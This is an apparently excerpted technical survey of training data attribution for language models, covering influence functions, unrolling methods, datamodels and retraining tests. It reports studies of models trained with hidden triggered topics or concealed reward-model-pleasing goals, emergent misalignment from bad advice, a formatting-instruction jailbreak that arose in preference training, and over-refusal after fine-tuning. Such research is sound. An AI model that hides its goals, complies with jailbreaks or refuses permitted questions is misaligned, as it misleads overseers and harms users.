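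Researchers disagree about how much insight models have into themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that its training data alone could not supply. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters achieve this. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies, although the ability doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour they were meant to describe, and imitation does not easily account for this. The effect appeared only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour.

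### Why causes are harder to report

These findings concern what a model does or how it changed, not why. An adapter can learn to report a cause only if the cause leaves a distinguishable mark on the weights, which it may not. An adapter can answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" just from the model's new tendency to discuss the topic. The news adapter recovered the gist of its models' training data, but many other sets of 100 stories would fit the same headline.

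Information can be hard to report even when the weights contain it. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the three-digit code that triggered each hidden topic. It failed all 100 tests on each of five models, about what random guessing would achieve. In an explanation they call partly speculative, they compare the task to working backwards from a program that outputs "yes" only when a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Someone reading the program can see that it may output "yes", but not which input would make it do so.

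Shenoy and colleagues found a similar limit with the Llama model that concealed 52 beliefs about reward models. Over 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of the 52 resulting behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 by generalising, without direct training. But it never stated the goal that connected the behaviours, which was to score well with reward models. The adapter had only learned to report one behaviour per model, so this omission doesn't show that the goal was absent from the weights.

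Researchers have done little to test directly whether a model can report what caused a change. The planted-behaviour labels described behaviours or subject matter, and Yoshida and colleagues told the language model that wrote their reference reports not to speculate about training data or causes. One could plant the same behaviour with each of several datasets and train an adapter to name the dataset used, but this would work only for datasets that change the weights in different ways.

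Without such training, a model can still produce a convincing explanation. Singh and colleagues cite research since the 1970s in which people invented reasons for their own behaviour. A language model's training data also contains a lot about how developers train language models. If someone asks a flattering model why it flatters, it may answer that human raters preferred agreeable responses. That could be true, but the model could give the same answer if the flattery came from synthetic documents. To find the actual cause, an investigator has to consult the training records or change the data and train again.

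## What it means for a training example to cause a behaviour

A claim that a training example caused a behaviour is a claim about what would have happened without that example. Finding every document about cakes in the training records therefore does not show which of them made the model talk about cakes. Researchers in training data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour, define "without" in several ways, which can lead to very different answers for the same example.

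The toy model with one weight shows how much the answers can differ. It trains on the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, and its weight settles at their mean, 6.

### Ways of leaving an example out

The simplest definition is the leave-one-out effect:

effect of an example = behaviour after training without it − behaviour after training with it

Without the 12, the weight settles at 4, so the leave-one-out effect of the 12 is −2.

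The same definition works for a group of examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) calls this the leave-T-out effect, where T is the set of examples removed. The group's effect is not always the sum of the individual effects. Suppose the training data are 2, 4, 6 and a hundred copies of 12, and that an output above 10 counts as harmful. The weight settles at 11.77. Removing any one copy of 12 lowers it by about 0.002, so every copy looks harmless under leave-one-out. Removing all hundred lowers it to 4. The individual effects add up to −0.23, while the effect of the group is −7.77. This is a practical problem because large text collections contain many duplicates and near-duplicates.

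*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a language model with 152 million weights that learned arithmetic from web text and synthetic examples. The researchers estimated how removing each block of text would change the loss on test problems after 100 steps of training. Worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average estimated effect was close to zero. But when the researchers deleted all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of random blocks. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have done worse partly because it was less familiar with the format.

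A narrower definition removes the example from one step of one particular run and keeps everything else the same, including the order of the other data. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, which Satoshi Hara and colleagues proposed in 2019. In the toy model, the first step moves the weight from 0 to 1.2, and the 12 contributes 0.6 of that. Without the 12, the weight is 0.6 lower after the first step, but each later step shrinks the gap by a fifth, leaving 0.009 after twenty steps. Removing the 12 from the twentieth step instead lowers the final weight by 0.30. By this definition, an example's effect depends heavily on when it appears in training.

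Two training runs on identical data end with different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. All three definitions so far leave this out. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's effect as the change it makes to the distribution of possible models. One can measure the change in the average behaviour over many random seeds, the change in its variance, or the overall distance between the distributions with and without the example. These measures can disagree. If with an example half of all runs output 5 and half output 7, and without it every run outputs 6, the example has no effect on the average but accounts for all of the variation. In a small regression problem from the paper, removing one training point moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions differ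 much more from run to run.

Random variation also makes the leave-one-out effect hard to measure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". If removing an example shifts the behaviour by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, an investigator needs tens of thousands of runs to detect it.

Finally, an outsider may have the training data and the final model but no way to repeat the original run. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that the outsider should measure how sensitive the final model is to an example, since they can't measure what the example contributed during the original run. Their reference test trains the final model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and compares the results, averaged over random orderings of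 the data. The test needs both runs because few models have fully converged, so further training would change the model even with the example included.

In the toy model, further training on all four numbers leaves the weight at 6. One further step without the 12 moves it to 5.6, and many steps move it to 4, so the measured sensitivity depends on how long the extra training lasts. It can also differ from the example's contribution to the original training. If a network could have reached either of two equally good solutions, an early example may have determined which one it reached. Further training without that example starts from that solution and may stay there.

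### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating the leave-one-out effect from the finished model. They came from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

The derivation replaces removal, which is all or nothing, with a gradual reduction in the example's weight in the loss. Let J(w) be the average loss over N examples and ℓ(w) the loss on the example in question. Reducing the example's weight by ε gives a new training loss:

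J(w) − ε ℓ(w)

At ε = 0 the example counts fully, and at ε = 1/N it is gone. Let w(ε) be the weight that minimises the new loss. The slope at a minimum is zero, so for every ε

J′(w(ε)) − ε ℓ′(w(ε)) = 0

As ε changes, w(ε) has to move to keep this equation true. Differentiating both terms with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

J″(w) × w′(0) − ℓ′(w) = 0

so w′(0) = ℓ′(w) / J″(w). This is the rate at which the minimum starts to move as the example loses weight. Assuming that it keeps moving at the same rate all the way to ε = 1/N gives the influence estimate:

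change in weight ≈ (1/N) × ℓ′(w) / J″(w)

The numerator is the example's gradient at the final trained weight. The denominator is the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly its slope changes. A given gradient moves the minimum less when the curvature is higher.

A network has many weights, so ℓ′ becomes a list of slopes and J″ becomes a matrix H, called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of weights. To estimate the effect on a behaviour f, such as the probability of a certain answer, one multiplies by the gradient of f:

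change in f ≈ (1/N) × (gradient of f) · H⁻¹ (gradient of ℓ)

In the toy model, the loss on the 12 is (w − 12)², and its slope at the finished weight is 2(6 − 12) = −12. The average loss has a curvature of 2. The estimated change in the weight is therefore −12 / (2 × 4) = −1.5, which gives a weight of 4.5. Retraining without the 12 gives 4.

The error comes from holding the curvature fixed. The 12 pulls the weight upwards and also supplies a quarter of the curvature. Removing it lowers the curvature from 2 to 1.5, and −12 / (1.5 × 4) is exactly −2. The minimum moves faster as the 12 counts for less in the loss, but the influence function extrapolates from the initial speed.

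Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for this by multiplying each estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's share of the curvature in the directions it affects. Here h is 1/4, so −1.5 becomes −2. They tested the correction on simple classifiers of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The uncorrected formula typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the corrected one was close to the result of retraining. The correction hardly matters in a large dataset, where one example usually supplies a tiny part of the curvature. It matters more when a model has at least as many weights as examples, because a single example may then supply much of the curvature in some direction.

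Neither version solves the problem of duplicates. Both estimate a group's effect by adding up individual effects, which gives −0.23 for the hundred copies of 12. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove an accuracy guarantee, but it requires different examples to act in mostly different directions, and copies all act in the same direction. Recomputing the curvature without the whole group would give the right answer in the toy model, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group tested.

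### What the formula measures in a large network

The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum and that there is only one. Both assumptions generally fail for large networks. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is trained to turn 1 into 6. The weights 2 and 3 work, as do 1 and 6 and every other pair whose product is 6. These pairs form a curve along which the loss is constant, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero, so the formula gives no answer.

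Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. At such a point the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and the minimum assumed in the derivation doesn't exist. After the toy model's first step, its weight is 1.2. Continued training without the 12 would raise the weight to 4, but the influence formula gives a fall of 2.7. A fall is the right sign for the effect of removing the 12, because continued training with the 12 would raise the weight to 6 instead of 4. The rest of the mismatch comes from unfinished training.

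In practice, researchers make the calculation possible by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the part that can make the curvature negative, and adding a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. Adding λ, which is called damping, prevents division by zero.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out that the altered formula estimates what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This is the solution to a modified training problem, which raises the existing model's loss on the example being removed while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to their present values. With λ = 1 in the toy model, the formula predicts a weight of 5, while the exact solution of the modified problem is 4.8 and retraining still gives 4.

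The researchers split the gap between the formula and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three arise because the formula approximates a different procedure: training that starts from the finished weights instead of from scratch, adds damping, and stops before convergence. The other two are errors in that approximation, one from extrapolating along a straight line and one from solving the equations approximately. The first three parts together accounted for most of the gap in every kind of neural network they tested.

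For five networks trained on handwritten digits, they deleted 20 random examples one at a time and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss. In the smallest network, the correlation was −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the finished weights, and 0.98 with the modified problem. In the deepest network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Twenty deletions are too few to estimate any one correlation precisely, but in all five networks the formula matched the modified problem much better than it matched either kind of retraining.

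Bae and colleagues take the poor match with retraining as a sign that the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer the further explanation that a single retraining is too noisy a standard for such small effects. Both explanations can be true. Averaging over enough seeds would distinguish their effects, since it would remove the noise but leave any mismatch caused by the formula estimating something else.

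The modified question covers much less of what someone investigating a model's history wants to know. It concerns small changes near the finished model, but an example may have mattered because it changed the course of training much earlier. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect the formula to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a global reorganisation of a model's representations.

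Wei and colleagues suggest that influence functions suit their sensitivity question better than the historical one, since influence functions and the sensitivity question both start from the finished model. But the fit in their experiments was only moderate. A plain product of gradients, without curvature, matched the effects of a short period of further training well on several tabular datasets, but the match worsened as that training continued. The match for influence functions declined less over time but never reached the same peak. Every method did much worse on an image classifier and a text classifier than on tabular data.

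### Approximating the curvature

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. Older methods solve the equations by repeated approximation, which can take thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Researchers studying language models use substitutes that require less computation.

These methods keep some curvature information because dividing by it discounts what an example shares with everything else and gives more weight to what is particular to it. Many training documents involve the same common features of text, such as punctuation, so the loss curves steeply in the corresponding directions. If a gradient has a component of 10 in a direction with curvature 100 and a component of 1 in a direction with curvature 1, dividing by the curvature turns these into 0.1 and 1.

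Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion weights. It treats each layer separately, ignoring any effect of a change in one layer on the curvature in another. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs vary independently of the gradients at the outputs. The curvature is then a product of two much smaller tables, one recording how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients do. For a layer whose weights form a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two tables have about 34 million between them. These steps make up an older method, K-FAC. EK-FAC adds a correction that keeps the directions K-FAC identifies but remeasures the curvature along each one.

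EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and far faster. The researchers measured accuracy against the modified problem of Bae and colleagues, not against retraining. They also left out the attention layers and could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. Even with a faster curvature calculation, the method has to compute a gradient for every candidate document. It needs the slow inverse calculation only once per question, because it can apply the inverse to the behaviour's gradient and then compare the result with each document's gradient.

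TrackStar, another approximation for language models, saves space by compressing each gradient with a random projection, which turns it into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), TrackStar then replaces the curvature with a record of how the compressed gradients of training examples and test questions vary together. TrackStar also scales the corrected gradients to length one, so that a few documents with huge gradients don't dominate every ranking. After this scaling, the scores can order documents by relevance, but they no longer predict how much the behaviour would change.

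The influence formula gives the same number if the training example and the test answer trade places, because the curvature matrix is symmetric. One can therefore also train on the answer and measure how the loss on the training examples changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, take a sentence the model has written and make two copies of the model, one trained for a few steps to make the sentence more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then rank training passages by how much the loss on each passage differs between the copies. This avoids computing a gradient for each passage. Because the ranking ignores the sign of the difference, a passage near the top may have made the sentence more likely or less likely.

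### Following the training run

If checkpoints exist, an investigator can follow an example's effect through the run instead of inferring it from the end. TracIn, a method from 2020, does this with simple accounting. Each time the model trains on an example, the loss on a test question changes by approximately

− learning rate × (gradient of the test loss) · (gradient of the example's loss)

TracIn reverses the sign, so that helpful examples score positively, and adds up these products over the saved checkpoints.

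The same accounting for the toy model's weight over twenty steps assigns +7.48 to the 12, +1.48 to the 6, −0.52 to the 4 and −2.52 to the 2. The total is 5.93, exactly the distance the weight moved. But removing the 12 would lower the weight by only about 2, and removing the 6 would leave the mean unchanged. The accounting divides up the actual movement and ignores how the other examples' effects on the weight would change if one were removed.

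A better estimate accounts for how later steps alter each change. In the toy model, each later step multiplies any disturbance by 0.8, which is 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature. Hara and colleagues' method multiplies an example's initial effect by the corresponding factor for every later step. Researchers call this unrolling the run. Adding up the effects of removing the 12 from each step gives a total of −1.57 after twenty steps, which approaches −1.5 as the run continues.

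That limit is the influence function's estimate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a general version of this result for real networks, under assumptions including a suitably shrinking learning rate and a run that settles at a local minimum. In flat directions, the unrolled effect may include an extra part that depends on the run's history. The proof doesn't assume that the loss has a single minimum, so it gives influence functions a justification that the original derivation lacks.

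Unrolling a long run exactly takes a lot of computation, but two main methods make it practical. One, SOURCE (2024), divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. The many factors within a segment then reduce to a short formula, just as repeated multiplication by 0.8 reduces to a power of 0.8.

*MAGIC* (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, avoids that approximation. It works backwards through the actual updates and computes the exact derivative of the final behaviour with respect to every example's weight in training. Saving the model after every step would allow this but, as *GUILD* (2026) explains, takes far too much storage for a large run. MAGIC instead uses a procedure called REPLAY, which stores fewer copies and recomputes the others as needed. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026),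 the computation required is comparable to that of training. Each backward pass covers only one test question, but the result can be used to predict the effect of removing any set of training examples.

Ilyas and Engstrom report near-exact predictions of what happens when they remove training data. However, an exact derivative gives only the slope at the starting point. In the toy model, it would give the same −1.57 after twenty steps. For a set of examples, it adds up the individual derivatives, so its prediction can also be wrong for a large group of duplicates.

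### How the optimiser and the length of the run affect accuracy

Most methods that unroll a training run assume plain gradient descent, but most developers train with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Removing an example from one step changes the weights and AdamW's running averages of past gradients and their squares, and the changed averages affect later steps. The effect also isn't proportional to the example's gradient, because AdamW divides by a quantity that depends on that gradient.

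Deng and colleagues derived a version of unrolling that follows the weights and both averages. To test it, they removed examples from single steps, reran the rest of training, and compared the resulting order of importance with the predicted order. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives results for a small image network and two language models.

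| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Following the real optimiser helped in every case, and in both language models it raised the correlation by at least 70%. But lower learning rates also gave better results, and at the higher rate the corrected method still ranked Llama's examples poorly. The remaining error comes mostly from treating the effect of removing an example as linear. Larger steps take the model further from the point where that approximation was accurate, and the errors build up over later steps. In two small image networks, accuracy rose steadily for examples closer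 to the end of the run. With very few steps left, the ranking was almost perfect at all three learning rates tested.

They also derived an estimate of the error that uses only information from the original run. It correlated with the true error at 0.83 to 0.89 in the two image networks, so an investigator might be able to tell, without retraining, which scores to distrust. These results support attribution for the last part of a gentle fine-tuning run, but give much less support for tracing a habit to a document from early in pretraining.

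Lee and colleagues ran into a more drastic limit when they applied MAGIC to a full pretraining run of 30,518 steps on a model with 86 million weights. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as it passed backwards through the run, which amounts to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run. The usual 32-bit number format stops at about 3 × 10³⁸, so nearly half of the scores overflowed. Disturbances shrink in the toy model, but they grow wherever the loss curves downwards. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was no better than chance could explain. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

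Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks correlated with the old one at 0.09 at most. But the most influential blocks still came from the same kinds of data. A claim that a kind of document caused a behaviour can therefore hold from one run to the next even when a claim about a particular document does not.

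### Learning from many retrainings

A different approach treats training as a black box. Datamodels, which Ilyas and other colleagues introduced in 2022, train many models on random subsets of the data and record how each one behaves. They then fit a linear predictor:

behaviour ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the examples in the subset

An example's score shows how much its presence changes the behaviour on average, and the method needs no gradients, curvature or checkpoints.

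Training the toy model on each of the six pairs of numbers gives weights of 7, 8 and 9 for the three pairs that include the 12, and 3, 4 and 5 for the three that don't. The 12 therefore raises the weight by 4 on average, twice its leave-one-out effect, because one number matters more in a set of two than in a set of four. Datamodel scores depend on the size of the subsets.

Random subsets can also reveal the joint effect of a few duplicates. If each example has an even chance of being in a subset, both copies of a duplicated example will be missing from about a quarter of the subsets. But a hundred copies will almost never all be missing together, so to measure the effect of a large group, someone has to suspect the group and remove it deliberately.

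The method's main drawback is that it requires training so many models. TRAK, from 2023, needs far fewer. It treats each trained model's output as if it depended linearly on the weights, compresses the gradients with a random projection, and calculates the scores directly. It then averages the scores over several models, which is important to its performance. Wei and colleagues had only one final model to work with, and TRAK's scores poorly matched the results of further training.

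Because these methods combine many runs, they estimate what a dataset tends to produce, which is what a developer needs when choosing data for the next model. But if a deployed model misbehaves because of an unlucky order of examples, averaging over other runs will hide the cause, and the investigator needs the checkpoints and data order from that model's own training run.

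## Does attribution find the real causes?

A retraining test checks attribution scores by removing or altering the highest-scoring examples, training the model again from the same starting point, and measuring the behaviour.

### What attribution has to beat

An investigator can test attribution scores by removing the 1,000 top-scoring examples, retraining the model, and checking whether the behaviour weakens. Training on less data might weaken it even if the scores are worthless, so a good test includes a control that removes 1,000 examples at random. Each condition also needs several runs to average out random variation.

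Attribution should also find relevant data better than methods that take less computation. Word-overlap search, usually with a formula called BM25, ranks training texts by how many words they share with the model's output and gives rare words more weight. A content classifier scores each example for a quality such as harmfulness. Neither needs gradients from the model under study. If removing the examples they pick changes the behaviour as much as removing those picked by attribution, the influence calculation has added nothing useful.

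### Finding a cause that is already known

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the test in the opposite order, first establishing a cause by retraining and then checking whether attribution could find it. They trained one small model on a full pretraining corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed sentences.

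The properties were four grammatical patterns and a collection of facts. One was the choice of reflexive pronoun, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself". Another was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing the sentences with such words lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

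Facts were harder to remove. The full model correctly recalled 18.8% of the 601 facts that the corpus supported well enough. The researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a recalled fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one half if that name was uncommon. The filtered model still recalled 15.1%. They therefore tested attribution only on the 52 facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

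For each case, they ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, and looked at the top ten. With the best of three influence methods, up to 86% of these sentences had the target property for phrases like "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for question word order and for words that need a negation, 35% for facts, and 30% for reflexives. But the pattern that reached 86% was also the only one that the larger models still handled well after filtering, perhaps because the filter had missed some sentences.

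Word-overlap search scored 100% on reflexives. The two versions of a test sentence differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one version's word-overlap score from the other's leaves a search for "himself". The same subtraction fails on facts because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search returns any sentence that mentions France. Word-overlap search matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on the rest.

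A top-ranked sentence without the target property isn't necessarily a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but a model can still learn from it that a masculine pronoun goes with "boy". For facts, a sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both names. The filter had also deleted some sentences with only one, so the scores for facts are probably a little too low. Other results look more like errors. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling of all gradients to the same length, which magnifies the effect of a single name in a very short text.

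Finding out whether the indirect sentences are real causes requires another retraining test. Sindlinger and colleagues did not run one, but they cite concurrent work by William Dai and others that did. In that work, removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so attribution probably finds some causes that a grammatical filter misses. The precision figures come from a single random seed.

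### Which bad advice causes misalignment

A harmfulness classifier can easily separate bad advice from good, so Paulo and colleagues tested attribution on a dataset where every example was bad. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on 5,900 career questions with wrong or unsafe answers. They then estimated how much each example contributed to the model's misaligned answers to 44 general questions. After removing a fifth of the data, they retrained the model 12 times for each condition, varying the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples.

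| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to a classifier | about 47% |

Removing the least influential bad advice from the training data made the model more misaligned. A model trained on only these examples still becomes misaligned, but they seem to dilute the effect of the more influential ones. Training on only the most influential 5% of the data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for a less influential 5%.

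The scores also predicted effects in the middle of the ranking. The researchers divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment fell fairly steadily from the most influential group to the least. It was 20 points higher with the most influential group than with a random tenth of the data, and 20 points lower with the least influential. Part of the difference comes from how strongly the examples teach anything. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of 95%.

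Paulo and colleagues could not explain what makes an example influential. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting data by these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did.

The ranking also depends on the model. The researchers repeated the analysis on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, and in all ten, removing the most influential fifth of the examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But while influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, the correlation between different models was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own. So an example can contribute much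 more to misalignment in one model than in another, even though both become misaligned on the same dataset.

### Deleting answers and rewriting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deletion with other ways of changing the same examples. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on 64,000 varied examples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. Using an influence function, they estimated how each example affected abstention on 300 separate questions. They then picked the 1,600 examples that seemed to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 that seemed to discourage it most. Each set was 2.5% of the data.

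Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had only weak effects, which were not reliably larger than those of making the same change to random examples. Sometimes abstention moved in the wrong direction. Varying the weight, or the number of examples selected (from 800 to 3,200), did not produce a clear pattern.

The researchers also kept the selected questions but replaced the answers with stock refusals to encourage abstention, or with stock promises of compliance to discourage it. Abstention rose with the refusals and fell with the promises, and the effect generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after training with the refusals.

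| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Examples thought to encourage abstention rewritten | Examples thought to discourage it rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Some of the gain came from models refusing too much. In OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% for one set and 68% for the other.

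The toy model with one weight shows that rewriting a training example can change the model even when the example has no leave-one-out effect. Deleting the 6 from 2, 4, 6 and 12 leaves the mean at 6, but rewriting it as 12 raises the mean to 7.5.

For the same reason, the success of rewriting is not evidence that the original answers caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues accept this and use influence only to choose which examples to modify. Their result does support using the scores to identify relevant questions. Both ends of the ranking contained unusually many questions that the model represented internally as unanswerable, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Choosing the examples where this representation was strongest worked about as well as choosing by influence for discouraging abstention. It worked much less well for encouraging abstention,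 probably because many of those examples already contained a refusal.

How much the selection matters also depends on the test. The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the unmodified model had a safety score of 0.79. Rewriting the answers that most encouraged refusal as promises to comply lowered the score to 0.33, but rewriting random answers lowered it almost as far, to 0.35. On another benchmark the gap was wider, with a score of 0.42 after rewriting the selected answers and 0.63 after rewriting random ones.

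### Why deletion worked in one study and not the other

Paulo and colleagues lowered misalignment by about 5 points when they removed the most influential 20% of the bad advice from their data. Luo and colleagues usually removed only 2.5% of theirs. If the effect shrank in proportion, removing 2.5% would lower misalignment by only 0.6 points. The very top examples should matter somewhat more than that, but the effect would still be hard to detect. Paulo and colleagues measured misalignment on 440 answers per run, which gives a sampling error of up to 2.4 points for one run and about 0.7 for the average of 12.

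The number of runs therefore matters too. Luo and colleagues repeated their random selections but compared them with single training runs for the influential examples. They fixed the order of the data so that reshuffling could not explain any difference, but this leaves open whether a small effect would be similar when averaged over other orders.

The datasets also differ in how uniform they are. All the career examples teach bad advice, and before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned. Removing the weaker examples leaves a dataset with a higher proportion of strong ones. In a varied collection of 64,000 examples, the other 97.5% can still teach a model when to abstain.

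An experiment with the full Tulu 3 collection suggests that the share of data removed matters even when the data is varied. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of unsafe answers. They removed the top 20% and trained models from three families on the rest. The success rate of an automated attack, which searches for text that will make a model comply with a harmful request, fell by up to 22%. Filtering with a language model as judge helped less. Much of the removed data looked harmless, including records of failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems. Luo and colleagues studied a different behaviour and used a different scoring method, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of removing more data.

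These results limit what an investigator can conclude from a high score. The bad-advice experiment is evidence that removing a certain fifth of the data lowers misalignment in a particular model. It does not establish the effect of any single example in that fifth, which would be far too small to measure in 12 runs. In Luo and colleagues' data, calling an example "influential" can mean little more than that its question is relevant and a different answer would have mattered.

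### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

In most of these tests, the researchers chose a dataset because they knew it would cause a certain behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a case that arose by accident. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, it refused before and after the training. When the request added "no more than 50 words", it always refused before the training but complied 95% of the time afterwards.

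The method compares activations instead of gradients. The researchers collected 150 prompts on which only the later version complied. They ran both versions' responses through the earlier model and computed

behaviour vector = average of (activations on the new response − activations on the old response)

Each DPO training example has an accepted and a rejected response, and its vector is likewise the activations on the accepted response minus those on the rejected one. The more closely this vector aligns with the behaviour vector, the higher the example ranks. The top-ranked examples had harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

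Goodfire then retrained the model from the earlier version with changes to the data. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000, or about 8%, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs reduced it by 78% but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty language models had written the responses. Removing every pair that involved the four models ranked as contributing most to the behaviour reduced it by 84%, but different ranking methods produced different sets of four, so that figure depends on the choice of ranking.

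With 30,000 pairs removed, the activation method beat random removal, a gradient method and a language model that judged toxicity. The gradient method and the language model did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Once the behaviour vector existed, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, against $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model.

Deletion worked here even though it removed much less than a fifth of the data, so the size of the cut cannot be the only factor. Thousands of the training pairs showed the behaviour openly by rewarding compliance with a harmful request. Swapping the responses worked better than deletion, as rewriting did, because it replaces training towards the behaviour with training against it.

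An investigator can trust this result more than most, because the behaviour was real, the data came from an ordinary training run, and the test included the obvious alternatives. But the researchers already knew about the behaviour and could produce 150 clean examples of it. They also tried grouping training pairs and random user prompts by similarity, without naming a behaviour in advance. One group contained harmful requests that the later model complied with, but the researchers don't claim this would have led them to the formatting instruction.

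### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

A standard influence function starts from a particular answer, so it may find training data that shares the answer's incidental content. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model whose answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The influence function gave high ranks to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, none of which explains why the model recommended violence.

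Their alternative is to ask which examples made the model represent a concept more strongly. They take a direction v in the model's activations that stands for the concept, such as "evil", and measure how far the activations a(x) on a test prompt point that way. This measurement replaces the loss on the answer in the influence formula:

influence on the concept = (gradient of v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the example's loss)

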